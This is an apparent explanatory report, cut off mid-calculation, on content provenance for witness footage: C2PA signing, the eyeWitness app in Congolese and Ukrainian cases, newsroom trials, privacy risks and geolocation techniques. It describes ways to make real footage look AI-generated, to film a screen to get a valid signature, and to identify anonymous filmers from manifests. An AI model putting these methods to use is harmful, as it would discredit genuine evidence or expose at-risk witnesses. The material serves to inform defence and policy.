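C2PA leaves the revocation check optional partly to protect the privacy of the person checking. Another reason, given in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *trust lists*, is that a timestamp shows the signature was made while the certificate was valid, so tools do not need to check for revocation when someone views the file. This works well for a stolen key, because signatures made before the theft remain trustworthy. It fails in a case like Nikon's, where the cameras had the flaw from the day the service started, so an early timestamp is no reason to trust a picture.

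A known solution to the privacy problem is for the issuer to publish a list of all the certificates it has revoked. A checking tool can then download the whole list and search it locally, so the issuer never learns which file someone is examining. C2PA forbids this method. Allowing it and making revocation checks compulsory is probably the most valuable change the team proposes. The team also proposes putting a timestamp inside the signed data, hashing the whole file (with extra signatures when someone needs to remove a location), requiring tools to give consistent results, and having independent experts audit certified products.

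C2PA has made some of these changes. It announced that version 2.3 of the standard updated how tools validate data and detect tampering (C2PA, 2026). Golaszewski and colleagues confirm that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of the changes they suggested, but find that version 2.4, published in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

Version 2.3 also addresses part of the offline problem. Signing certificates can now reflect how secure the device is, so a tool could distinguish a phone with protected hardware from a program on a laptop. In January 2026 there was still no guidance on how to show these security levels to viewers, and Young and colleagues warn that each platform may show them differently.

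The two research teams' accounts of the conformance programme can both be right, because one describes products that sign content and the other describes products that check it. The Microsoft researchers write that the programme defines and enforces security levels for signing certificates, while Golaszewski and colleagues write that it sets no security requirements for checking tools. C2PA says the programme, which it launched in late 2025, helps ensure that any product displaying a Content Credentials badge handles the data accurately. The two certified tools that gave opposite answers about the pug show that the programme does not yet do this reliably.

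All the faults that Golaszewski's team found look repairable. The repairs require no new cryptography, but many companies would have to agree on them and each do some extra work. The new laws do little to speed up the repairs, because California lets a manufacturer comply by following a widely adopted standard, even if that standard still has faults.

### Making a real recording look fake

A government that wants to discredit Nadia needs to make real media look fake, whereas the attackers so far have mostly tried to pass off fakes as real. Young and colleagues show that provenance technology can help with this too. They call tricks that make authentic media look synthetic, or synthetic media look authentic, "reversal" attacks.

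In their main example, an attacker puts an authentic photograph into an AI editing tool and makes a trivial change, which in a still from Nadia's video might be to a patch of sky. The tool signs the result and adds its usual watermark. Nobody has forged anything, and every statement in the manifest is true, including the record that AI modified part of the image. The attacker then spreads this version. A crude checking tool reads the watermark and reports that the picture is AI-generated or AI-modified, and many people will conclude that the shooting never happened.

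In a related trick, an attacker has an AI system produce a near-copy of a genuine picture, runs the copy through an AI detector, and presents the correct result, "synthetic", as evidence against the original. Attackers who have worked out how an AI watermark is made can also add it to an authentic recording.

Better displays would make the first attack less effective. Young and colleagues want checking tools to show a thumbnail of the original picture and mark the area that changed, so that viewers could see that the soldiers and the crowd are unchanged. Platforms would have to keep those details and share them. The researchers also suggest that photographers could one day store their manifests in a shared system, where anyone could find the original with its earlier date. If Nadia's phone signed the video, she can already publish the original herself, but a witness with an unsigned recording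 has no signed original to compare with the doctored copy.

Design can reduce this problem but probably can't remove it. Phones increasingly touch up photographs with AI without the user noticing, and the Microsoft researchers expect that it will remain hard to tell cosmetic changes from material ones. The laws on AI output make the problem harder, because a tool that follows California's rule on hidden marks will add the mark this attack depends on.

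### Filming a screen

The simplest way to get a signature on a fake is to play an AI-generated video on a good monitor and film it with a phone that signs its recordings. The phone is genuine, nobody alters the file, and the manifest correctly records that a camera captured the footage at a certain time. The result would pass verification under even a perfect version of the standard, because the phone did record the light that reached its lens.

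A camera can collect evidence about whether it was facing a screen. Friedman's focusing-distance record was an early version of this. Sony has made cameras for news organisations that record depth information as they take a picture, so a checker can see whether the subject was three-dimensional or flat. This makes it harder to pass off a picture of a screen as a picture of a street. The check is less useful when the real subject is flat, such as a document, or so far away that differences in depth are hard to measure. It also helps only people whose cameras have this feature, and Nadia was filming on a phone.

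Better sensors may close some of these gaps, but footage of a shooting staged with actors would still carry a valid signature. To rule out staging, an editor has to check other people's footage, the location and what is known about the person who filmed it.

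## Where has signing helped to establish that a recording is genuine?

Signing has been most successful in court. Lawyers have used recordings from a secure camera app to help convict two militia commanders in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and to support claims over war damage in Ukraine. Newsrooms have also started to sign what they publish, but much of that work is still experimental.

### The eyeWitness app

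The International Bar Association (IBA) launched the Android app eyeWitness to Atrocities in 2015. According to the IBA's *Technology meets justice* (2025), footage of atrocities was often inadmissible because nobody could show where it came from or who had handled it since. The app adds the GPS coordinates, date, time and device details to anything filmed in it, and keeps the encrypted recording out of the phone's ordinary gallery.

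The eyeWitness to Atrocities app computes a hash as the user records. When the user uploads the recording, the system computes a second hash and compares the two, as the International Bar Association explained in May 2025. LexisNexis, a legal information company, stores the recording on a secure server, and a log shows who has opened it and when. Specialists call this method controlled capture. A guide quoted in dev.ua's *The eyeWitness to Atrocities app capturing Russian war crimes* says that recordings made this way also carry a cryptographic signature.

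Anyone who receives Nadia's video can check its C2PA signature, whereas a court that receives an eyeWitness recording depends more on the organisation that runs the app and looks after the file. The advantage of eyeWitness is that the original goes straight to the server, without passing through a platform that might discard its data. Any party to a trial may ask how such software works, and Just Security's *Incorporating Digital Technology in the Investigation of International Crimes* warns that the evidence may be at risk if nobody can supply documents explaining it.

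The developers also planned for hostile soldiers searching a user's phone. Users can disguise the app as a calculator, and entering a wrong PIN opens the phone's normal photo gallery. These features don't protect someone if soldiers see them filming.

### A militia trial in the Congo

In May 2012 fighters from the Democratic Forces for the Liberation of Rwanda (FDLR), a rebel group, killed 14 people in the South Kivu village of Lumenje and, nine days later, about 30 in the village of Kamananga. In 2018 a military court sentenced two FDLR commanders to life in prison for crimes against humanity and war crimes. According to *New technology used in Congolese trial for first time*, this was the first mass crimes trial in which a Congolese court received photos and videos as evidence.

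The app did not exist in 2012, so it could record only what the attackers left behind. In 2017 and 2018 WITNESS, eyeWitness and TRIAL International, a Swiss organisation that supported the victims, helped with new missions to collect evidence. WITNESS's *Use of Video Evidence leads to Justice in Democratic Republic of Congo* describes how one of the victims' lawyers filmed mass graves in the villages in July 2017. The judges saw an extract from that video. The team used the app on these missions to show where and when they had filmed, and that nobody had altered the files.

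A video of a grave could come from almost any war, so it helped that the app's data tied the pictures to these villages. But the data could not show who had filled the graves five years earlier. According to TRIAL International's *Opening of a trial for crimes against humanity and war crimes*, the investigators' evidence and testimony identified the two defendants. To prove a crime against humanity, prosecutors must also show that the killings were part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and pictures of graves alone cannot show that.

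The organisations do not mention any claim by the defence that the footage was fake, or say how much weight the judges gave to the app's data. Guy Mushiata of TRIAL International said that the atmosphere in court "switched dramatically" when the footage was shown. That was presumably because of what the footage showed, so an unsigned video might have had the same effect.

In the Just Security article, international lawyers who worked on the case call it the first in which any court admitted photographs taken with eyeWitness, but they conclude that photo and video evidence alone "will never be enough" to secure a conviction. Their caution is more convincing because they had good reason to promote the app. They also worry that a trial may be unfair unless the defendant has help from someone who understands the technology well enough to question it.

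### War damage in Kharkiv

The IBA's May 2025 announcement describes four court cases in Kharkiv, Ukraine, that relied on eyeWitness footage. Three were claims in the commercial court for damage to non-residential property. In the fourth, a business challenged a tax decision, arguing that its tax filing was late because bombing had destroyed its financial documents and computer systems.

Controlled capture suits this kind of dispute. Someone who photographs her own ruined warehouse has an interest in the result, so a court might wonder whether the damage is older than she claims or whether the warehouse is hers. A protected date and location help with both doubts. Serhiy Denysenko of CyberLab, a Ukrainian group that analysed the app, told dev.ua that police cannot always reach places near the front line to record the damage themselves. The app's data cannot show who fired the shell or what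 the repairs will cost.

The IBA says the footage met the courts' requirements, but does not say that anyone had disputed it. The IBA's president said evidence from the app "cannot be altered or challenged". A matching hash supports the claim about alteration, but the other side can still challenge what the pictures show or argue that someone staged them.

By May 2025, people in Ukraine had submitted more than 55,000 recordings through the eyeWitness app. Human Rights Defenders, a blog, gives a worldwide total of more than 85,000, along with more than 104 legal dossiers for bodies such as the United Nations and the International Criminal Court. Submitting a dossier does not mean anyone relied on it. The IBA names five court cases, which is probably an undercount, because a Ukrainian lawyer who represents eyeWitness told dev.ua that investigators were using much of the material in cases whose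 details are still confidential.

### Ukraine's public broadcaster

Suspilne, Ukraine's public broadcaster, is using signatures to let readers check whether a picture really came from the broadcaster. In July 2026 Suspilne launched a test version of Content Credentials on its website. Readers can click a "cr" mark on a photo to see who published it and how it was edited. Suspilne says the feature covers only photos so far, with audio and video to follow.

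Suspilne's managers want to help audiences distinguish its work from AI-generated images and wartime disinformation. In Digital Watch's *Lightning Talk #91 Inclusion of the Global Majority in C2pa Technology* (2025), the product manager Kyrylo Lesin adds that signatures could help services such as Google Discover, which select the stories people see, to recognise trustworthy journalism. He thinks these services lack good signals for doing so.

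In *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, the Japanese journalist 小寺 (2026) drew a similar lesson from the October 2026 Media Provenance Summit in Tokyo. He wrote that people once expected C2PA to help expose fakes, but that the task is now to sign real content because AI output has become so hard to recognise.

Suspilne can sign only a small part of its output at capture. BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, paid for two professional cameras that do this, according to CEETV's *BBC* (2026). That is too few for a broadcaster that is covering a war and has a national network of local channels. Suspilne can sign other pictures when it publishes them, but that signature identifies the publisher and doesn't verify the capture.

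In April 2022 a fake video with the BBC's logo falsely reported that Ukraine was behind a missile attack that killed 57 people at a station in the Donbas. "The only thing we could do was tweet denials," Laura Ellis, the BBC's head of technology forecasting, told IBC, a broadcasting trade organisation. Signing genuine reports would help with such a fake only if viewers had learned to expect a signature on everything from the BBC. A broadcaster can meet that expectation by signing all its output, but a bystander who films an event on an old phone has no way to sign the recording.

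### Newsrooms

France Télévisions was the first broadcaster to use the C2PA signing standard systematically every day, according to *France Télévisions leads the way with operational adoption of C2PA* by Rat (2025), who directs the company's technology lab. Five months earlier, Pennington (2025) had reported that no broadcaster had implemented the standard. In Norway, a collaboration called Project Reynir aimed to bring C2PA to 80% of newsrooms by the end of 2026, according to *Media Provenance* by Bevan, Earnshaw and colleagues.

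Several better-known examples are demonstrations or trials:

- For a trade show in September 2024, the EBU (2024), an association of public broadcasters, prepared a demonstration with the BBC, Truepic and others that covered every step from capture to broadcast.
- The news agency AFP ran a trial during the 2024 US presidential election. It plans to finish a trial for video with the software company Dalet in early 2027, as 久遠 (2026), in *仏AFPとDalet、ニュース動画の来歴証明で提携 C2PA標準を配信ワークフローに統合へ*, reports.
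- BBC's *Content Credentials* (2025) describes work with a video camera that signs at capture. The team also combined real footage with AI-generated backgrounds to show how credentials reveal such changes.
- Reuters and Sony showed how signed live footage could reach editors almost immediately.

Demonstrations like these show that the equipment can work together, but they are weaker evidence about real disputes. In the BBC's demonstration, for example, the team made the manipulated video themselves and wanted viewers to discover how they had made it.

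Adobe's Premiere editing software supports C2PA, but 小寺 reports that the specialised programs many broadcasters use to edit news do not. He advises newsrooms to measure how many credentials survive their own production process. Photographers can sign still pictures through Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* for $24.99 a year, but the service did not cover video as of December 2026.

### Has a signature defeated a public denial?

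CBC/Radio-Canada, Canada's public broadcaster, gives the liar's dividend as one of its reasons for signing, according to Armstrong's *Building Trust in the AI Era* (2025).

In the published accounts of the Congo trial, the Kharkiv claims and the newsroom projects, nobody publicly calls a signed recording fake and then has to back down because of the signature. The signatures and the records behind them may have deterred opponents from calling the recordings fake, or perhaps nobody would have done so anyway.

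A signed recording is probably harder to prove genuine after a public denial than at a trial. The Congolese judges held two weeks of hearings and could ask how the app worked. But if an official calls Nadia's video a deepfake on television, most viewers will never check it with a verification tool, and those who do may get conflicting results, as happened with the Nikon picture.

### Signing after verification

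Much of the footage that newsrooms receive from witnesses is unsigned, and signing it later cannot add information that the phone did not record. But an organisation that has checked the footage can sign its own findings.

Suppose Nadia had filmed the shooting on an old phone and sent the unsigned video to the BBC. BBC Verify, the team that checks such material, would compare the location and weather with other sources, examine the metadata and search for earlier copies online. The BBC could then summarise these checks in a manifest, tie the manifest to the published video with a hash and sign it. Viewers who found an intact copy elsewhere could trace it to the BBC.

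BBC Verify published its first article with this feature on 4 March 2024, according to The Living Library's *Mark the good stuff*. Bevan and colleagues explain that the BBC built signing into software the team already used, so it added almost no work for the journalists. Charlie Halford, a BBC engineer, said in June 2025 that the public trial had covered only "about five pieces of content". Readers could see how the BBC had reached its conclusions, but nobody reported that a signature had resolved a dispute over any of those pieces. In the BBC's earlier research, provenance information had a mostly neutral effect on trust.

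This kind of signature proves that the BBC vouched for the file, but not that Nadia's phone recorded the shooting or that nobody altered the video before the BBC received it. The signature would be just as valid if the journalists had made a mistake. Certificates for publishers have the same limit. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explains that they confirm an organisation's identity and make no judgement about its editorial position.

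Investigators can also sign earlier, when they save a post before it disappears. Starling Lab's *Witness Servers* (2024) describes a prototype that does this with several witnesses. When a researcher saves a web page, the system prompts other institutions, such as Harvard's Library Innovation Lab, to save it independently at the same moment, and the copies carry signatures. Matching copies would make it very hard to claim that the researcher had doctored the page. They would show that Nadia's video was online at that time, but not when or where she filmed it.

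Both methods can help people whose phones don't sign recordings, because someone else provides the signature. They also depend on that person or organization having the time and interest. BBC Verify had about 60 journalists when the trial began, and they do much besides checking video. By 2025, Ukrainians had submitted tens of thousands of recordings to eyeWitness alone.

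## Whose authentic recordings will stay unsigned?

Even a large newsroom can check and sign only a small part of the footage that strangers send it. For any other recording, a signature will depend on the person filming, her device and the apps that carry the file. Castellanos and Santos (2026), in *Do We Need a Right to Reality?*, write that most content still carries no provenance. New phones will reduce that share, but some recordings will never be signed, and some witnesses have good reason not to want a signature.

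### Which devices sign

Google's phones come closest to signing everything they record. According to Jetstream's *Google Pixel 8, 9, and 10 to Add C2PA Content Credentials* (2026), the Pixel 10 signs every photo by default, and in May 2026 Google announced video signing for the Pixel 8, 9 and 10.

Apple followed in September 2026 with Reference Image, a camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. The camera's sensor signs the raw pixels, and if the owner asks, Apple's servers later turn them into a viewable picture that carries Apple's signature. The system is Apple's own and does not follow C2PA. It signs photographs but not video, and the owner has to switch to the mode before taking the picture, which someone who sees a soldier raise a rifle is unlikely to do. Apple (2026) sells the cheaper phone from $1,199. At launch the mode was unavailable in China, where Apple cited regulatory requirements,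 and people in the European Union could view reference images but not take them.

Samsung does almost the reverse of Google. PetaPixel's *Samsung's Image Authenticity Approach is Backward and It's AI's Fault* (2025) reported that the Galaxy S25 attached Content Credentials to pictures edited with AI but not to ordinary photographs. PhoneArena later reported that Samsung was extending this record of AI edits to older Galaxy phones. Hollister heard four Samsung executives answer questions in February 2026 and judged, in *AI deepfakes are a train wreck and Samsung's selling tickets* (2026), that the company felt little urgency about the problem. Samsung was the world's largest phone maker until 2025, so its decisions affect far more witnesses than Google's do.

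In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to sign its pictures, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Sony charges a subscription for signing still pictures. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after the Z6 III signed a fake picture. These cameras matter to photojournalists, but a bystander usually has only a phone.

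From 2028, California's rule for new devices should raise the number of phones that sign, but only as fast as people replace the ones they have. Suppose every phone sold from January 2028 signs by default, and people in a rich country replace their phones at a steady rate, every four years. By January 2030, half the phones in use there would sign. If phones in a poorer country stay in use for eight years, counting second and third owners, only a quarter would sign by then, and the country would not reach half until 2032. These lifetimes are assumptions, and the calculation overstates the poorer country's share because second-hand phones arrive there years after their first sale, and manufacturers have no duty to switch signing on in phones they sell there.

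Even a new phone will not sign recordings if its owner has removed the maker's restrictions, because it fails the software check that secure signing depends on. WITNESS listed these "jailbroken" phones among the 14 dilemmas in its 2019 study, and observed that people in dangerous places often rely on technology that is old or that they had to hack to make it work. C2PA expects that signing tools will not run in pirated software, and warns that some companies may limit their tools to newer devices. The exclusion of modified phones is hard to remove, because a forger could exploit any exception made for honest witnesses.

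Since version 2.0 of the C2PA standard, signing software has needed a certificate that leads back to C2PA's trust list. C2PA acknowledges that this may make it harder for individuals and small groups, such as community media, to sign their own material.

### How signatures get lost

Even if Nadia's phone signs her video correctly, the signature may be gone by the time anyone else sees it. Screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file strip its credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. A screenshot is a new picture of the screen, so it contains no part of the original file. Platforms and messaging apps re-encode a video when they compress it to save bandwidth, and the new file no longer matches the manifest's hash.

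A platform can preserve the history of a compressed video by signing a new manifest for its own copy, as editing software does. California's duty on large platforms should encourage this from 2027. The duty will help less with footage that passes from person to person before anyone posts it publicly. Nadia might send her video to a cousin abroad through a chat app that compresses it. If the cousin then records the screen and posts the recording, the platform has no provenance to preserve.

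A watermark could reconnect some of these copies to their manifest, but only if Nadia's camera added the watermark and someone stored the manifest. She can also avoid some losses by sending the original as a file attachment, which many apps don't compress.

If the person who filmed a video keeps the original, a reporter can ask for it later and check the signature. This makes a lost signature less serious than one that never existed. But the reporter has to find that person first, and by then they may have deleted the video, lost the phone or gone to prison.

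### Old recordings and other cameras

Recordings that people made before their devices could sign them will also stay unsigned. WITNESS pointed out in March 2025 that this older material could remain online indefinitely. It will also remain important in court, because trials can come years after the crimes. In 2018, Congolese judges convicted two militia commanders in a case about killings from 2012. Judges who try today's crimes in the 2030s will be watching footage from today's phones.

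Security cameras and drones also produce unsigned evidence. California's rule is broad enough to cover many new models, but a shop may keep its existing camera for years. A witness who cannot export the footage may film the shop's monitor with her phone. If the phone signs that video, the valid signature shows only that the phone filmed something in the shop on Tuesday, for example, when the dispute is about what the security camera recorded on Monday.

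### A rough calculation

A simple formula shows how these losses combine:

share of recordings that arrive signed = share of phones that can sign × share of those with signing left on × share of signatures that survive transmission

Suppose that 40% of phones can sign recordings, 80% of their owners leave the feature on, and 25% of signatures survive. Then only 8% of authentic recordings (0.40 × 0.80 × 0.25) would reach viewers with a signature, and the other 92% would be unsigned.

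All three inputs are assumptions. The survival rate is probably the least certain, because general statements that "most" upload paths strip credentials don't supply a percentage. It also matters most in this example:

| Change to the example | Recordings that arrive signed |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Nobody switches signing off | 10% |
| Every phone can sign | 20% |
| 75% of signatures survive | 24% |
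| Every phone can sign and 75% of signatures survive | 60% |

On these numbers, making platforms preserve signatures would reduce the share of authentic recordings left unsigned slightly more than putting signing into every phone would. Doing both would still leave four in ten unsigned.

An average also doesn't show who is in the unsigned group. Suppose that among people filming a protest in a rich democracy, 70% have a phone that signs, 90% leave the feature on and 60% of signatures survive. About 38% of their recordings would arrive signed. If the figures for people filming under a government that searches phones were 15%, 40% and 10%, only 0.6% of their recordings would arrive signed. Old phones, fear of exposure and indirect ways of getting footage out tend to affect the same people, so the differences at each step multiply into a much larger one.

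### What provenance data can give away

The second factor in the formula, the share of people who leave signing on, depends partly on safety. A manifest can include the time, place, device and creator's name, and one of these can be enough to identify someone. If Nadia's video carries precise coordinates, anyone who opens the manifest can find the window she filmed from.

Details that look harmless separately can identify a person when combined. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk* (2026) describes how Nicolas Baudoux, a Belgian journalist, used free data from an American broker to see where a colleague had been. The data covered only two weeks of phone locations, but Baudoux said it was enough to identify people. This data was unrelated to content provenance, but an activist who posts signed photographs for months,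 each with a time and place, leaves a similar record of their movements.

Kaye and Dixon (2025) reviewed the C2PA standard in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, written for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. They found that cameras and editing programs built on C2PA can automatically generate precise location data and details about the creator, and that developers can connect the system to commercial and government identity schemes. Some creators want their names permanently attached to their work to protect their rights, while others want to stay anonymous. The standard calls for people to opt in and lets them remove some sensitive data, but Kaye and Dixon warn that the companies implementing it could override both protections.

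WITNESS anticipated much of this in 2019. Several of its 14 dilemmas concern surveillance, the silencing of people who fear exposure, and control over stored data. It argued that people who document abuses under authoritarian governments are often already under surveillance, and might give up more privacy to meet rising expectations of proof.

WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, published in July 2026, describes seven scenarios in which someone uses provenance data against the people who made or viewed a recording. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* recounts several of them. In one, a documentary filmmaker gives her name, email address and country when she installs editing software. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the option to turn this off is in an advanced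 menu she has never opened. Months later she anonymously sends a press freedom group a clip of managers confronting workers, but the file includes her name.

In another scenario, a human rights organisation takes far more care and is still exposed. It leaves its name off footage from a conflict zone, where its staff are at risk, but signs its work openly in safer countries. Both sets of files contain the name of the same uncommon signing tool. A hostile government searches an index of published manifests, finds which organisation uses that tool, and combines this with what it knows about who works in the area. So few people there use the tool that the organisation is probably the source of the footage.

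Signing and checking can also leave records on other people's servers. A timestamp service can log the signing device's connection and the time, and a server that stores manifests can log who looks one up. WITNESS notes that the C2PA specifications do not require anyone to tell the people involved or ask for their consent.

WITNESS also considers that a government could pass a law requiring journalists to register with a national authority before they can sign anything. The standard would need no changes to allow this. In the near term, WITNESS is more worried about well-meaning regulators who require credentials without understanding what else the requirement makes possible. C2PA agrees in its own assessment of possible harms that states could misuse the system for surveillance, including through legislation.

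The seven scenarios are invented, so they do not show how often such cases occur. But they rely on ordinary features of the system, such as default settings, public manifests and server logs. In the filmmaker's case, no attacker is needed until someone opens the file.

### Filming the crackdown in Iran

In January 2026, during the Iranian authorities' crackdown on protests, guards at checkpoints searched people's phones. For anyone who had filmed the crackdown, the most obvious danger was the video itself, because a guard who found it in the gallery could tell, even without a manifest, what the phone's owner had been doing.

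The ways to reduce that danger also tend to destroy provenance. Someone can send the video to a friend and delete it before reaching the checkpoint, but the surviving copy may be compressed. She can carry an old spare phone, but it probably can't sign. At the time, even the Pixel 10 signed only photographs; Google did not announce signing for video until May. A specialised app could sign video, but a guard might find it. Nearly all the video people took without such an app will therefore stay unsigned permanently.

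A witness in a similar crackdown in 2030 might have a phone that signs video by default, so she wouldn't need a suspicious app. But if the guards seized her phone and found the signed original of a video that someone had posted anonymously, they would have strong proof that it came from her, for the same reasons that a signature convinces a court.

Apple's system would create other difficulties for her. Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that the phone stores the signed sensor data as a "digital negative". After Apple's servers have developed it, the phone moves the negative to the deleted photos for 30 days, where a guard who knows to look could find it. The reference image also keeps everything the owner later edits out of the ordinary photo, so if she blurs a friend's face, she can't publish the proof without showing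 the face. C2PA handles this better because editing software can sign the blurred version and list the original as its source.

Cutting off the internet would also weaken the evidence of when a picture was taken. In Apple's system (Apple, 2026), the phone establishes the time by collecting one trusted timestamp before the picture and another after it. It normally requests a new timestamp about every 15 minutes. If the government shuts down the internet for five days, the phone can prove only that the picture was taken at some point in those five days.

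### Signing without giving a name

The usual reply to these worries is that a signature doesn't have to identify anyone. WITNESS itself recommends that provenance record how someone made a recording but not who made it. Google explains on a help page that viewers of a Pixel photo see a company as the signer, for example "Info by Google LLC". Apple uses the same signature on every reference image and promises that an outside observer cannot tell whether two of them came from the same phone. Gregory praises Apple for separating trust in an image from the photographer's identity.

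Redaction is a second protection. A witness or newsroom can remove an assertion, such as the location, without invalidating the rest. This isn't fully reliable, because an earlier version of the manifest may exist elsewhere. C2PA warns that if a service lets people look up manifests through a watermark or fingerprint, they may find the unredacted version. A service that helps Nadia recover a lost signature could therefore also reveal her location.

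Cryptographers can also hide the link between a signature and its owner. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, compares four ways to do it:

| Method | Can viewers link two recordings to one signer? | Can the issuer recognise the certificate? | Does the current standard support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A self-made certificate under a pseudonym | Yes | There is no outside issuer | Yes |
| A new certificate for every recording | No | Yes | Yes |
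| Unlinkable signatures | No | No | No |
| A zero-knowledge proof added after signing | No | No | Partly |

The first method suits an artist who wants the public to know that all her works come from the same unnamed person. It would not help Nadia much, because no trusted authority vouches for the certificate. The Pixel 10 uses the second method. Because the issuer can still recognise each certificate, the protection depends on what records the issuer keeps.

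With an unlinkable signature, Nadia would hold a credential from a trusted issuer and use it to create a fresh proof for each recording. The proof could show, for example, that she works for a particular news agency, without revealing which of its photographers she is. Even the agency could not tell, so no government could force it to name her. A zero-knowledge proof does something similar with an ordinary certificate. It lets a viewer check that a trusted authority issued the certificate and that the signature is valid, without seeing the certificate. Paquin has built prototypes of both, but existing checking tools can't read the results.

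None of this helps if too few people use the same system. The human rights organisation in WITNESS's scenario was exposed by using a tool that hardly anyone else in the region used. An Apple signature doesn't name anyone, but it narrows the search to people with one of two expensive phones. If most phones signed in the same way by default, a signature would reveal much less about the phone's owner. Privacy is therefore an argument for wide adoption, though critics fear that wide adoption will make unsigned recordings look suspicious. Anonymity can also depend on the company running the system. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers objected to Apple's guarantee because it relies on Apple's own cloud.

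Specialised apps such as ProofMode give a witness more control. Tella, an app for documenting human rights abuses, can encrypt a recording's metadata and keep the recording out of the phone's main gallery. According to WITNESS's 2019 study, Tella's users once had to choose between filming with the phone's normal camera, which was familiar but left the extra metadata unencrypted, and filming inside Tella, which was safer but required them to open the app first. A witness may also not realise until later that what she filmed was important.

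### Can a witness freely refuse?

California's law lets Nadia switch signing off, but she can use that choice only if she knows the setting exists and can bear the consequences of switching it off. The filmmaker in WITNESS's scenario did not know about the setting.

Suppose viewers today believe 80% of signed recordings and 70% of unsigned ones. Nadia gives up ten percentage points of belief by leaving hers unsigned, which may be a reasonable trade for safety. If signing becomes normal and belief in unsigned recordings falls to 40%, she gives up forty points, even though her signed video would be no more convincing than before. She would then be under far more pressure to accept the risk of signing, without any change in the law. These figures are invented, and experiments are needed to test whether belief really falls in this way.

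Platforms could add to the pressure. Paquin can imagine them flagging or prioritising content with a verified origin, much as the web came to favour secure HTTPS sites. Kaye and Dixon warn that a system can rate content as less trustworthy merely because it lacks C2PA data. WITNESS fears that platforms will require provenance data that is risky to share, and that people who challenge the powerful will then have to choose between visibility and safety.

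The best argument for signing by default is that it lets Nadia wait to choose whether to share a signed recording. Nobody can add a capture signature after recording, but she can keep the signed original somewhere safe and post a copy without the manifest. If an official calls the video a fake, she can then decide whether to give the original to a court or a reporter she trusts. This works only if she gets the original off her phone before anyone searches it, and if no service has stored a copy of the manifest that others can find through the posted version.

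Better privacy would give a witness fewer reasons to refuse to sign a recording, but it wouldn't help a witness whose phone can't sign. *Semantic Non-Assembly* (2026) proposes a verification system that doesn't retain photographers' identities, but acknowledges that only recordings from participating manufacturers' devices would have positive verification in legal and regulatory settings.

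## How have investigators verified conflict footage without metadata?

Investigators were verifying unsigned footage years before any phone signed its recordings. They compare the hills, buildings, shadows and uniforms in a video with sources that the person filming did not control, such as satellite images. This comparison, the core of open-source investigation, can establish where and when someone filmed an event, and sometimes who committed a crime. The work is slow, and some recordings contain very little that investigators can compare.

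### Why the metadata is missing

Suppose Nadia filmed the shooting on an old phone that can't sign its footage. The phone would still write ordinary metadata into the file, such as the date and perhaps the coordinates, but most of this would disappear when she posted the video. In 2019 tests, the IPTC found that Facebook kept a few Exif fields about a picture's rights and removed the rest. Platforms do this partly to protect users. *Sending encrypted photos while preserving metadata* (2020), a guide from Amnesty International's Citizen Evidence Lab, explains that the data can reveal a lot about the photographer, especially if it includes a location.

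Compression causes further losses. YouTube makes two new files from each uploaded video and discards the original, according to *Getting to the source* by Magnet Forensics, a company that sells forensic software. Anyone who downloads the video gets a file with new metadata and could mistake the new date for the date of filming. The main guide to this work, the UN human rights office's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, tells investigators to look for other ways to verify a file once a platform has stripped its metadata.

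### Tracing the video back

An investigator who finds Nadia's video online first looks for earlier copies. A reverse image search looks for pictures on the web that are similar to a still from the video. If the still turns up in a three-year-old post about another war, the investigator knows within minutes that the caption is false.

Finding no older copy proves much less than finding one. OHCHR recommends the phrase "first copy found online" because someone may have deleted an earlier post, or the video may have circulated in private groups before it became public. A new fake also has no older copy to find. In 2014 a YouTube video of a boy under fire in Syria drew more than eight million views, and BBC Trending reported that it was probably not a fake. A Norwegian film director then said he had staged it in Malta, according to Exposing the Invisible, a guide for investigators. Trying to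 match the buildings to a street in Syria would have failed, which should at least have raised doubts.

The investigator also tries to contact the person who filmed the video. Nadia could send the original file with its metadata, and any clips she made just before and after. But the investigator may be unable to find her, or contact might put her in danger. If so, they can study the account that posted the video. Its other posts may suggest whether the owner was in the city that week, or show ties to one side of the conflict. OHCHR advises that not knowing who made a recording doesn't generally prevent investigators from authenticating it, because they can test what it shows.

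### Working out where

Geolocation means finding where the camera was. Investigators list the fixed features in the picture, such as peaks, road junctions, roofs and trees, then look for a place where satellite images show them in the same arrangement. Shop signs, speech and vegetation can narrow the search to a region.

Investigators can then use aligned landmarks to work out exactly where the camera stood. If a water tower appears directly in front of a mountain peak, the camera was on the straight line through both. A second pair of aligned landmarks gives another line, and the camera stood where the two lines cross. One matching feature is weak evidence, because many villages have a mosque beside a road, but a ridge, a bend in a track and five buildings in the right positions are very unlikely to match the wrong place.

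### Working out when

Chronolocation, finding the date and time of filming, often starts with old satellite images. If a wall appears in the video but not in an image from November, the video is later than that image. If the wall is gone in an image from the following June, the video is earlier than that one. The precision depends on how often satellites photographed the place and how often anything there changed. Investigators can also check the weather, since rain in a video should match the records for that day.

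For the time of day, investigators can use shadows. The height of an object and the length of its shadow give the sun's elevation, meaning its angle above the horizon:

elevation = arctan(object height / shadow length)

Only the ratio matters, so an investigator can measure both in pixels, as Bellingcat's *Shadow Finder*, the manual for a free tool, explains. Bellingcat is an investigative group that specialises in open sources. The elevation then leads to the time through a standard formula:

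sin(elevation) = sin(latitude) × sin(declination) + cos(latitude) × cos(declination) × cos(hour angle)

The declination is the latitude at which the sun passes directly overhead that day. It ranges from about 23.4° south in December to 23.4° north in June, and is zero at the equinoxes. The hour angle is the time before or after the sun's highest point of the day, converted to degrees at 15° per hour.

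Suppose a post 2.0 metres high casts a shadow 1.15 metres long on level ground, at 11° north on an equinox.

1. The elevation is arctan(2.0 / 1.15), or about 60°.
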